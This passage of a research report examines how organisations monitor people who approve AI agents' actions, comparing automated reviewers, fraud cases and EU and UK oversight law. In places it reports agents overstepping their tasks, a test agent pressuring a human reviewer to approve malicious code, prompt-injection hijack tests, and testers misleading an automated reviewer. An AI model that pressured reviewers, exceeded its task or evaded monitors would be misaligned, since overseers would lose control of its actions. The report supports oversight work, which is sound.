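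They suggest "streak audits", in which a second reviewer checks long runs of approvals by one person. This makes sense for code review, where someone who approves 37% of changes has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of approving any given ten in a row. It works badly for permission prompts, because someone who rightly approves 99.5% of requests has a 61% chance of approving the next hundred. They also suggest showing reviewers their approval trend next to the defects that surfaced later, which is more useful because it includes actual mistakes.

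### Signals for monitoring approvers

Mitchell and colleagues propose a wider set of measures in their position paper. The table compares them with the evidence available so far.

| What to track | Warning sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | It shrinks while approvals stay level, or doesn't grow with the complexity of the request | People spent longer on defects they caught in the small study by Dissanayake and colleagues |
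| Disagreement with the agent | It declines over time or as requests get more complex | Yu and colleagues found a decline but couldn't link it to errors |
| Requests for more information | The approver stops asking when the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Planted errors | The approver misses them | Studies of airport screeners and paid testers |
| Audits of past decisions | A second reviewer disagrees | Studies of hospital overrides and pollution readings |
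| The agent's writing style | It becomes more confident or easier to skim as the approver tires | New proposal, untested |

Mitchell and colleagues label the two untested measures as their own ideas and draw the others from earlier research, mostly in other fields. Nobody seems to have tested whether an alarm based on any of these measures would identify the people who make the most mistakes when approving an agent's actions.

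The signals don't carry over directly from one field to another. For the disagreement signal, Mitchell and colleagues cite Ancker and colleagues' New York study, in which clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. An approver worn down by an agent's requests would more likely accept a larger share, because approving is the easier response.

A decline in disagreement could also mean that the agent has improved. An organization can check by planting tests of constant difficulty at a steady rate. If the approver refuses fewer real requests but catches as many tests as before, the agent has probably improved. If the approver also catches fewer tests, they have probably become less vigilant.

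Tracking whether approvers ask for more information seems promising for high-stakes actions, but it would identify only people who have stopped looking, not those who misread what they find, as some of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did. In interviews before that experiment, 12 regular AI users described many signs of their own inattention, such as short messages to the agent. But a short message can also come from someone who knows exactly what to ask, and the researchers concluded that no single behavior was a consistent sign of inattention.

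Mitchell and colleagues warn that their measures amount to workplace surveillance and are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. If approvers know that opening a file counts as diligence, they can open it without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives approvers less reason to fake diligence than a penalty would.

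### Replacing approvers or supporting them

Anthropic and OpenAI instead have a program handle most approvals. Anthropic's auto mode judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's actions alone. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has to ask before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent answers those requests.

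In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would interrupt the user. Auto-review approves 713 of them and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and stops to ask the user about the other 3.

The best argument for this approach is that without it there is often no review at all. Trębacz and colleagues say frequent interruptions push users to turn off the sandbox or write rules that allow any Python command, as many Claude Code users have done. A program can examine every request without getting tired, and paid testers caught far fewer planted commands than auto mode did. In tests with artificial examples, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent dangerously exceeded its task. It refused 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious hidden instructions, or 90.2% when the test included destructive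 deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI presents Auto-review's approval of 99.1% of requests from the company's own work as a success, but Anthropic treats a 97% approval rate among people as a sign that they approve by reflex. Neither rate shows how many bad requests got through. Anthropic also says that auto mode refused something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and calls this evidence that auto mode does useful work. But in Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly refused 0.4% of acceptable actions. At that rate, a session with 26 acceptable actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one needless refusal.

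Anthropic also commissioned 720 attempts to hijack its models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Without auto mode, about 0.09% succeeded against its latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

Both companies acknowledge limits. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Anthropic's March post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. When auto mode missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes.

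Mitchell and colleagues would rather improve the conditions in which people review. They want organizations to limit workloads, separate the approver from the person who benefits from the result, and stop rewarding sheer output. On this view, people do poorly with today's prompts partly because the prompts and working conditions are bad. Taking away routine approvals could also leave people out of practice when a difficult case arrives. They also worry that companies may use approvals to train agents. If tired people approve confident summaries without checking them, training could produce agents that write more such summaries.

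*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives this side some support. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action individually blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. Yan doesn't claim a reliable difference between the two, so people can apparently do about as well as a program when prompts use plain language and overreaching actions are common. Such actions made up 39% of the total here, far more than most approvers would see.

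Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful with the rest. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They mostly chose "ask me" as the rule, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

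Better displays may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions weren't meaningfully more accurate.

The two sides propose different remedies but agree on some points. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks before human review and limits on what an agent can do without asking, and both companies still leave some decisions to people. For routine commands, the evidence favors an automated reviewer over a user who has stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's advice to rely on human review for high-stakes changes is sensible but untested, because neither side has measured how well a careful, rested expert reviews them.

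### Auditing the approvals that remain

When a program handles the routine requests, each person makes very few decisions. In OpenAI's illustration, only 3 actions in 10,000 reach the user. Someone whose agents took 10,000 actions a month would need almost three years to make 100 decisions. Even one planted test a month would make up a quarter of the requests that person reviews. At that volume, the organization can have a second person review every decision.

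People also overrule the automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that a user can approve one recently refused action for a single retry. The reviewer takes that approval into account but can refuse again. These overrides, like doctors' overrides of medication alerts, are a good place to look for mistakes. By default, Codex keeps its session records on the user's own computer, so an auditor who suspects a compromised approver would want a copy somewhere else.

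Neither check covers dangerous actions that the program wrongly approves, because no person sees them. The organization also needs to re-review a sample of the program's approvals.

Where people still approve everything by hand, an automated reviewer could silently check the requests they have approved and flag the approvals it disagrees with for re-review. OpenAI did something similar when it tested Auto-review on requests that its users had approved. If the automated reviewer disagreed with 0.9% of approvals, as the 99.1% figure implies, an expert would have 90 cases to read out of 10,000. This check would not find mistakes that both the person and the automated reviewer missed.

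The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an agent under test tried to pressure a human reviewer into approving malicious code, and the reviewer refused. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, security chief at the technology company Infineo, says that overwhelmed reviewers are a bigger threat to ordinary organizations than manipulation. He also points out that a person could hand the job of approving to an AI agent without anyone noticing. A fingerprint reader or a physical security key could confirm that someone was present, but not that they read the request.

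As of December 2026, no AI laboratory or other company appears to have published error rates for individual people who approve agents' actions. Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors in production, including approval rates, delays and user overrides, but the list doesn't include how often each user is wrong. Anthropic's March tests of auto mode used 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Some were included because an employee had refused them, and others because they were flagged afterwards. Anthropic didn't report how many were in each group, which would have given a rough idea of how much the employees missed.

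Companies may keep such figures private, but many probably lack the records to calculate them. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that a company record, for a sample of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had, how serious they were, and whether they were found during the review or later. If reviewers caught 30 defects and another 20 were found afterwards, the reviewers missed at least 40% of the defects in the work they reviewed. Adding each reviewer's name to the record would give a minimum miss rate for every reviewer with enough cases.

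## Case reports of mass signing, fraud and collusion

In older industries, lawyers, journalists and bank inspectors have examined individual approvers after something went wrong. In two of the cases below, people signed thousands of documents with little or no review. In the other two, bank employees evaded checks by their colleagues, possibly with inside help.

### Thousands of affidavits a month

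In many US states, a mortgage company must go to court to foreclose on a home. Part of its evidence is an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee claims personal knowledge of the facts of the loan. Reports emerged in 2010 that a few employees were signing these by the thousand, a practice called robo-signing. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* traces the concern to depositions (sworn testimony before a trial) by staff at GMAC Mortgage, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo.

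Jeffrey Stephan headed the document team at GMAC, which became Ally Financial. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reports that his job was to read the documents for accuracy and legal justification. ProPublica reports that he testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. Neither he nor his team verified the contents. He also signed without a notary present, although the affidavits needed one to count as evidence.

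The monthly count alone was reason to investigate. A full-time employee who works about 168 hours a month and does nothing but sign has about 60 seconds per document at 10,000 documents a month, and about 100 seconds at 6,000. If a proper check against the loan records takes ten minutes, one person can do about 1,000 a month. A company can make this comparison for every signer without opening any documents.

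Re-reviewing the documents might have revealed less than the count. If 99% of the affidavits happened to be correct, an expert who checked 50 of them would have a 61% chance of finding no errors, and might conclude that Stephan was careful. The count would show that he couldn't have been, but not how many homeowners his carelessness had harmed.

A lawyer exposed the practice by questioning Jeffrey Stephan in a contested foreclosure. According to the transcript, *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, he had already given depositions in other cases. GMAC could have discovered the practice earlier by asking him to explain, step by step, how he had handled one recent document. An auditor can ask any approver to do the same.

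A Chase employee testified in May 2010 that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". An approver who relies on an agent's summary of its own checks similarly has only secondhand knowledge of those checks.

Ally halted evictions in 23 states after Stephan's admission, but ProPublica later found that GMAC was still relying on documents he had signed. When an approver fails an audit, the organization also has to decide what to do about that person's past approvals.

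### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In many US states, a health insurer must have a company doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the insurer's coverage policy, and to use medical judgment. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one the company accepted for the procedure. If it wasn't, the software proposed a denial, and a company doctor approved it. The doctor's role was much like that of a person approving an AI agent's actions, except that each approval denied a patient's claim.

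In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about this system, called PXDX. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months, roughly 3,000 per working day. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

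Cigna already had figures it could have used to detect careless review. Every month it sent its doctors a scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. For other kinds of cases it listed handling times, according to a later ProPublica story reposted by PNHP. It listed four minutes for a prior authorization, a request to approve expensive care in advance. Some doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job that quickly.

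One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was himself a doctor. Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If patients appeal wrong denials at the same rate as other denials, successful appeals would reveal at most 1 in 20 of the wrong denials.

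Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from getting care. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

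The two sides disagree partly about what the doctor was there to check. If the doctor only has to confirm that a claim doesn't match the policy, the software has already done most of the checking and a few seconds may be enough. If the doctor has to decide whether this patient needed the test, the doctor needs the patient's file. Van Terheyden's denial may have been correct by the first standard, but the independent reviewer found it wrong by the second. An organization has to decide which standard applies before it can measure an approver's miss rate.

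No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. A federal judge dismissed the patients' claim for benefits but let two other claims go ahead. According to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the patients had not yet asked the court for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the trial was set for November 2027.

Cigna could have learned much sooner how well the system worked by having an outside doctor re-review 200 random denials each quarter using the patients' files. It could also have planted a few claims that clearly deserved payment in each batch to see whether its doctors ever caught one.

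### Alerts at Société Générale

The French bank Société Générale had plenty of people checking its traders, and they noticed many irregularities. Jérôme Kerviel's job was to profit from small price differences between similar investments, with little exposure to the market as a whole. From 2005 he also made unauthorized bets on whether markets would rise or fall, and hid them with fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. By January 2008 the bets had reached €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing them, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the €1.5 billion he had secretly made in 2007.

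Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report by the bank's inspectors, describes two main checks for a trading manager. The first was to compare the trading desk's net position with its limit of €125 million. Kerviel's manager did this properly, but the fictitious trades made the net position look small. The second was to look regularly at how each trader had made his profits and which trades he had entered. The manager didn't do this, and the inspectors concluded that doing so would have exposed the fraud.

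Kerviel's desk had no manager for two and a half months in early 2007. In March, he validated the earnings of his own main trading account, and by the end of that month his hidden position had reached €5.5 billion. Software that stops people from approving their own work would have blocked that validation.

Kerviel's trades set off 75 alerts according to *SocGen Pounded on Losses and Revelations* (2008), or 93 according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. Staff who followed up on an alert tended to accept his explanation, which he sometimes supported with forged emails. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex questioned the bank about his trading. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) found that a control department and his manager accepted Kerviel's answer without verifying it, although it contradicted what Eurex had told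 them.

The inspectors found that the control staff had rarely broken any rules. The staff carried out the checks in their procedures but didn't always look further, and they didn't report anomalies to their superiors, even very large ones, unless the procedure required it. An audit that checked only whether staff had handled each alert according to the rules would probably have rated them well.

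Kerviel's 75 alerts are hard to interpret because neither article gives the number for other traders. If a typical trader set off 60, his total would mean little. The bank could have made this comparison by grouping alerts by trader, but *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* describes controls split between business units, which would have made the whole pattern harder to see.

Other warning signs were clearer. Kerviel declared that he had earned €25 million in 2007 from trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to the strategy he was supposedly using. In July 2007 a more senior manager learned of two cash borrowings of €500 million each, an abnormally high amount, but did not react.

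A trading assistant from a separate department was the person best placed to check Kerviel day to day. He entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. He also recorded seven accounting adjustments of more than €50 million each, though such adjustments rarely exceeded €1 million. When colleagues asked him about a discrepancy, he passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged.

The inspectors saw signs of collusion but couldn't question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts. The controls failed whether he was an accomplice or merely trusted Kerviel too much, because the assistant's colleagues thought information from Kerviel came from an independent department.

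Kerviel's fraud finally came to light through a calculation of how much capital the bank needed to cover the risk of its trading partners defaulting. He had entered 947 fictitious trades and later cancelled them, but the bank had no procedure for checking cancelled trades. A weekly count of cancellations by trader would have been a simpler check and would probably have drawn attention to him earlier.

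The bank could also have required staff to get evidence from someone other than the trader before closing an alert about him. The same rule would suit AI agents. An approver who doubts an agent's action should check the affected files or ask someone outside the task, not just ask the agent to explain itself.

### Guarantees missing from the accounts in Mumbai

Société Générale's staff could see Kerviel's trades in the bank's systems, but the accounts of Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large state-run bank in India, contained no trace of the fraud there. A manager at a Mumbai branch, later helped by a younger subordinate, carried out about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions between 2011 and 2017, according to a Reuters story carried by Astro Awani. The two men issued guarantees that let the jeweler Nirav Modi and his uncle borrow from the overseas branches of other Indian banks.

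The branch sent the guarantees over SWIFT, a network banks use to exchange messages about payments. Firstpost says each SWIFT entry required at least three officials: a maker, a checker and an authorizer. Yet the Reuters account involves only two people. A third official may have helped or approved the messages without looking, or one person may have used more than one official's login. Firstpost treats this as an open question. An auditor could start to answer it by comparing the logins behind each message with records of who was at work that day.

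PNB hadn't connected SWIFT to its core banking system, the software that holds its accounts, so staff had to enter each guarantee in both. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, Indian police allege that PNB staff left the fraudulent guarantees out of the core system. An auditor looking only at the accounts would have found nothing wrong, because they were incomplete but consistent. But SWIFT also produced a daily report, and an independent person comparing it with the core system should have noticed the first fraudulent guarantee within a day or so.

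PNB also had a rule that nobody could stay in the same position at a branch for more than three years, but an executive told Business Standard that the bank hadn't enforced it. If the manager was already in his post when the fraud began in 2011, the rule would have required him to move by 2014.

The fraud came to light in January 2018, after the manager had left. When one of Modi's firms asked for new guarantees, bank officials demanded full collateral. The firm replied that it had never needed any before, so the officials searched the records and found no trace of the earlier guarantees. The bank discovered the fraud because the firm was dealing with a different employee, which is what rotation rules are meant to ensure.

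Narayan (2018), in *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India*, argues that the remedy must be strongly enforced ethical standards. Those would help, but a daily comparison of SWIFT messages with core banking records would have worked even if the branch had remained corrupt. PNB's response was closer to this. According to The Quint, it set up a separate unit to check most of the branches' SWIFT messages against the core banking system and then reauthorize them.

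An organization that uses AI agents could have the same gap. If an agent has a password that lets it bypass the approval software, the approval log will look perfect because it omits every action taken with that password.

### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes the Report to the Nations, the largest regular survey of people who defraud their own employers. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

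| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Nearly half the ACFE cases involved collusion, and their median loss was $224,000, about four times the loss from people acting alone. ACFE suggests that groups can bypass controls more easily, but each extra member is also another person who might reveal the fraud. If groups do bypass controls more easily, their frauds might be expected to last longer, yet the median duration was the same. Groups took more money per month, perhaps because they tend to form where there is more to steal.

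ACFE asked each examiner for the single largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. The figures therefore don't represent fraud in general. Selecting the largest cases raises the typical loss, and probably also the share of cases that involve collusion. Suppose every examiner had handled five cases, and a case with several perpetrators was always larger than one with a single perpetrator. If only 13% of all cases involved collusion, about 50% of the reported cases would, since 1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50. Real cases don't follow this pattern exactly, but the true share could be well below the 49% in the survey.

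Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%, management review 13%, account reconciliation 5% and automated monitoring 3%. Another 4% were discovered by accident. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

Tips could also help expose bad approvers. A colleague may know that someone approves requests without reading them, or hear a requester boast of having a friend who always says yes. But people need a safe way to report this. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32%), which is a problem if the supervisor is involved or is pressing for quick approvals.

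ACFE also reports that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, but its figures fit an increase of roughly 20%. ACFE compared the 71% of employee whistleblowers who had received training with the 29% who hadn't. However, 67% of the organizations in the survey trained their employees, so about 67% of whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference.

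### Frauds that nobody discovered

These are only the cases that somebody discovered, so they can't show how common careless or corrupt approval is, or what share of all frauds each detection method catches. Tips expose 43% of discovered frauds, but if organizations discover one fraud in ten, tips expose only about 4% of all frauds. Some methods of concealment may also work so well that they never appear in a survey. Nobody discovered Kerviel's secret bets in 2007, when they made €1.5 billion, and perhaps nobody ever would have if he had stopped then.

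Warning signs are hard to judge for a similar reason. ACFE found that 84% of perpetrators had shown at least one of 20 warning signs, such as living beyond their means, but it didn't survey honest employees. In 17% of cases, the perpetrator had an unusually close association with a vendor or customer, a sign that seems relevant to approvers. If 50 out of 10,000 employees commit fraud, and 5% of the honest ones also have such a relationship, the sign would flag about 8 fraudsters and 500 honest people. It could help an auditor choose whose approvals to re-review, but it wouldn't justify an accusation.

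Hindsight also makes it easy to find a check that would have caught a particular person. Whether a count of cancelled trades would have caught Kerviel depends on how many trades his honest colleagues cancelled, and on whether he would have changed his methods if he had known about the count. Re-reviewing a random sample of approvals avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the cases before anyone knows which are bad.

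### Rotation and mandatory leave

Job rotation moves people to another post after a fixed time. Mandatory leave makes them take an unbroken vacation while someone else does their work. Both give a second person a chance to notice things that don't make sense, and both work best against frauds that need constant upkeep. Kerviel had to keep replacing his fictitious trades before anyone tried to confirm them, and the inspectors thought this was probably a major part of his workload. Two weeks without access to the bank's systems might well have exposed him. When the inspectors later looked for similar frauds, they examined, among other things, how much vacation other traders had taken.

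In ACFE's survey, organizations with job rotation or mandatory leave had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the others, and discovered frauds after 8 months instead of 12. Only 27% had such a policy. ACFE combines the two measures, so the figures don't show which one works better.

The figures also don't show that either measure caused the difference. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, including employee support programs, where the median loss was 36% lower. Such programs aren't designed to catch fraudsters, so part of the 49% difference for rotation and leave probably reflects better management in general. The difference in duration is slightly stronger evidence, since organizations with and without support programs took equally long to discover frauds.

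Frauds by perpetrators who refused to take vacations caused a median loss of $250,000 and typically lasted at least 18 months. This fits the idea that the perpetrators stayed at work to keep the fraud hidden. But colleagues also have more time to notice that someone never takes a vacation when a fraud lasts longer.

An approver's leave can expose fraud or collusion only if the replacement takes over fully. It won't expose anything if the replacement leaves awkward questions for the approver's return, or if the approver keeps approving requests while away. The organization should suspend the absent approver's access and let the replacement refuse requests.

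The auditor can also look at what requesters do while an approver is away. Suppose a requester who normally submits 20 requests a month submits none during an approver's two-week absence. If requests arrive independently, the probability of this is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Among 400 requester-approver pairs, there is about a 2% chance that it would happen to at least one. The auditor should first find out whether the requester was also on vacation.

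Neither measure would reliably catch Maya, the invented approver who passes two false payments a year for a friend. Her past approvals need no upkeep while she is away, and she can wait until she is back to approve the next one. Rotation would limit how long she could continue, but like random assignment, it can send requests to people who know less about them.

### Random pairing

If every risky request needs two approvers, software can choose them at random so that neither the requester nor a corrupt approver can arrange the pair. If two approvers in a pool of 20 are corrupt, the software will pair them for 1 request in 190. In a team of four, it will pair them for 1 in 6. Random pairing therefore offers little protection to a small branch or team unless it can share approvers with others.

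Little evidence supports pairing two approvers at random. The studies of customs inspectors in Madagascar and pollution auditors in Gujarat looked at assigning a single checker at random. Nobody seems to have tested whether random pairing reduces losses by itself.

### Separate reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree, such as the guarantees PNB sent and the guarantees in its accounts. It is separate if whoever compares them neither requests nor approves transactions, and if the people being checked can't edit both records. For an AI agent, one record could be the approval log and the other a list of actions from the database or payment service that carried them out.

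Account reconciliation exposed only 5% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, but it typically did so within 8 months, compared with 12 months for tips. This may be because reconciliation tends to catch frauds that are easier to find. It can also fail if the wrong person does it. Perpetrators had forced or altered account reconciliations in 7% of cases. In July 2007, staff at Société Générale noticed a discrepancy between the trading records and the accounts, but accepted the explanation Kerviel gave through his assistant.

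Of the measures described here, I think separate reconciliation is the best first step for an organization. Software can compare every action with the approval records every day, and nobody has to use judgment unless the records disagree. But it finds only actions that nobody approved or that differ from what somebody approved. If an approver carelessly agrees to delete the customer table and the agent deletes that table, the records will match.

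## Legal duties and the effects of monitoring approvers

Reconciliation can't catch a careless approval, so an organization also has to check how well its approvers judge requests. Some laws call for competent human reviewers, and others limit how an employer may monitor them.

### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These are certain safety-related systems in regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, exam supervision and credit scoring (Annex III). An agent that ranks job applicants falls into the second group, but a coding agent that deletes a duplicate table would normally fall into neither, so the oversight rules don't cover most of the approvers described so far.

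The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires the supplier to build a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, but an overseer could be aware of this tendency and still approve everything.

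The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could plausibly include enough time for each decision, but the article doesn't define the term.

Neither article requires anyone to test the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance testing doesn't easily fit a requirement like Article 14. *Automation bias in the AI Act* says that the law concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Part of the difficulty is that showing a reviewer relied too much on a recommendation requires knowing the right answer,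 which planted tests would supply.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. Suppose each of them confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%, and they will disagree on 18%. If they instead confirm the same 10% and never disagree, the second person is probably copying the first, or the same thing misleads them both. Counting disagreements would be an easy way to check, but the Act doesn't require it. The Act also allows EU or national law to waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

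As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a duty that covers all AI systems, including coding agents. Organizations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

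Technical standards might eventually specify how to test an overseer, but they are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

### Rubber stamps in the UK and second signatures in Singapore

Under Article 22A of the UK's data protection law, a decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated, so careless review can change a decision's legal status. If the decision also has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, the organization must tell that person about it and let them respond to it, contest it, and obtain human intervention.

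Under *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), a person must really be able to influence the decision before it applies, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Like the scheme by Hsu and colleagues in the first section, this test covers what reviewers do as well as the approval settings. The ICO put more detailed guidance out for consultation in March 2026 (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organizations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

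An earlier ICO post says reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. A high approval rate doesn't show whether they do, since careful reviewers of a good system also approve nearly everything. A company could better demonstrate careful review by showing that its reviewers catch most planted errors.

Banking supervisors have their own rules about second approvals. Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021), banks should follow a "never alone" principle, so that no single person can carry out a sensitive system function. The principle governs who holds which powers, so a bank could satisfy it even if its checker never read anything. None of these rules explicitly requires an organization to test its reviewers.

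### When the scoring tool is high-risk

An AI tool that scores approvers may itself be a high-risk system, because Annex III includes AI that monitors or evaluates people's performance and behavior at work. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), performance includes the quality of someone's work, and behavior includes how likely they are to follow workplace rules. The table applies the draft to some of the tools suggested in earlier sections.

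| AI tool | Probable classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Warns an approver, and nobody else, about a doubtful approval | Not high-risk |
| Scores each approver's decisions for their managers | High-risk |
| Sends dangerous requests to the approvers with the best test scores | High-risk, because it assigns work by individual behavior |
| Looks for collusion, only to protect the company's assets | Not high-risk, unless the company also uses the results to evaluate staff |
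| Looks for patterns in a team's past decisions, using anonymized data | Possibly exempt, since the draft exempts a similar audit of hiring decisions |

The fourth row is the least certain. A company that finds a corrupt approver will usually want to dismiss that person. The draft guidelines mention "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behavior, so using the results for discipline could bring the tool back into the high-risk category. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the draft isn't binding, and the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

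If a scoring tool is high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 will also apply to it. The company will need a competent person who can overrule the scores, and that person may become careless too. A company that wants to avoid these duties could start by simply counting missed tests in a spreadsheet, which probably isn't an AI system.

A spreadsheet with approvers' names contains personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company must have a lawful basis for keeping it, state its purpose, and keep no more data than that purpose requires. Systematic monitoring of staff often requires a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the supplier's information when they prepare one.

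Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That is long enough to estimate a miss rate from planted tests, but far too short to detect one approver favoring one requester, which took seven and a half years of refusals in the earlier example. A company that only wants to plan training would find it hard to justify keeping every approver's decision times that long. It could keep the detailed times briefly and the decisions themselves for longer.

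Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that EU countries and collective agreements can give workers more protection. In Germany, for example, a works council (a body that employees elect) has a say in whether an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. Tests of approvers can still work under these rules. Airport screeners, for instance, know that the X-ray machine sometimes shows them fictional bombs, but they don't know when it will.

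### What monitoring does to people

Many employers already monitor their staff. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. Researchers call such monitoring electronic performance monitoring, which includes recording calls, counting keystrokes and tracking vehicles.

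*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The final version, published in 2023, covers 94 samples with 23,461 people. Monitored workers had higher stress whatever form the monitoring took, but their attitudes were more positive when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 samples, many of which probably overlap with those in the other review. They report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column converts each correlation into a comparison between two randomly chosen workers, one monitored and one not, assuming equal group sizes and bell-shaped distributions.

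| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Chance that the monitored worker has more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 44% |
| Stress | 0.11 | 56% |
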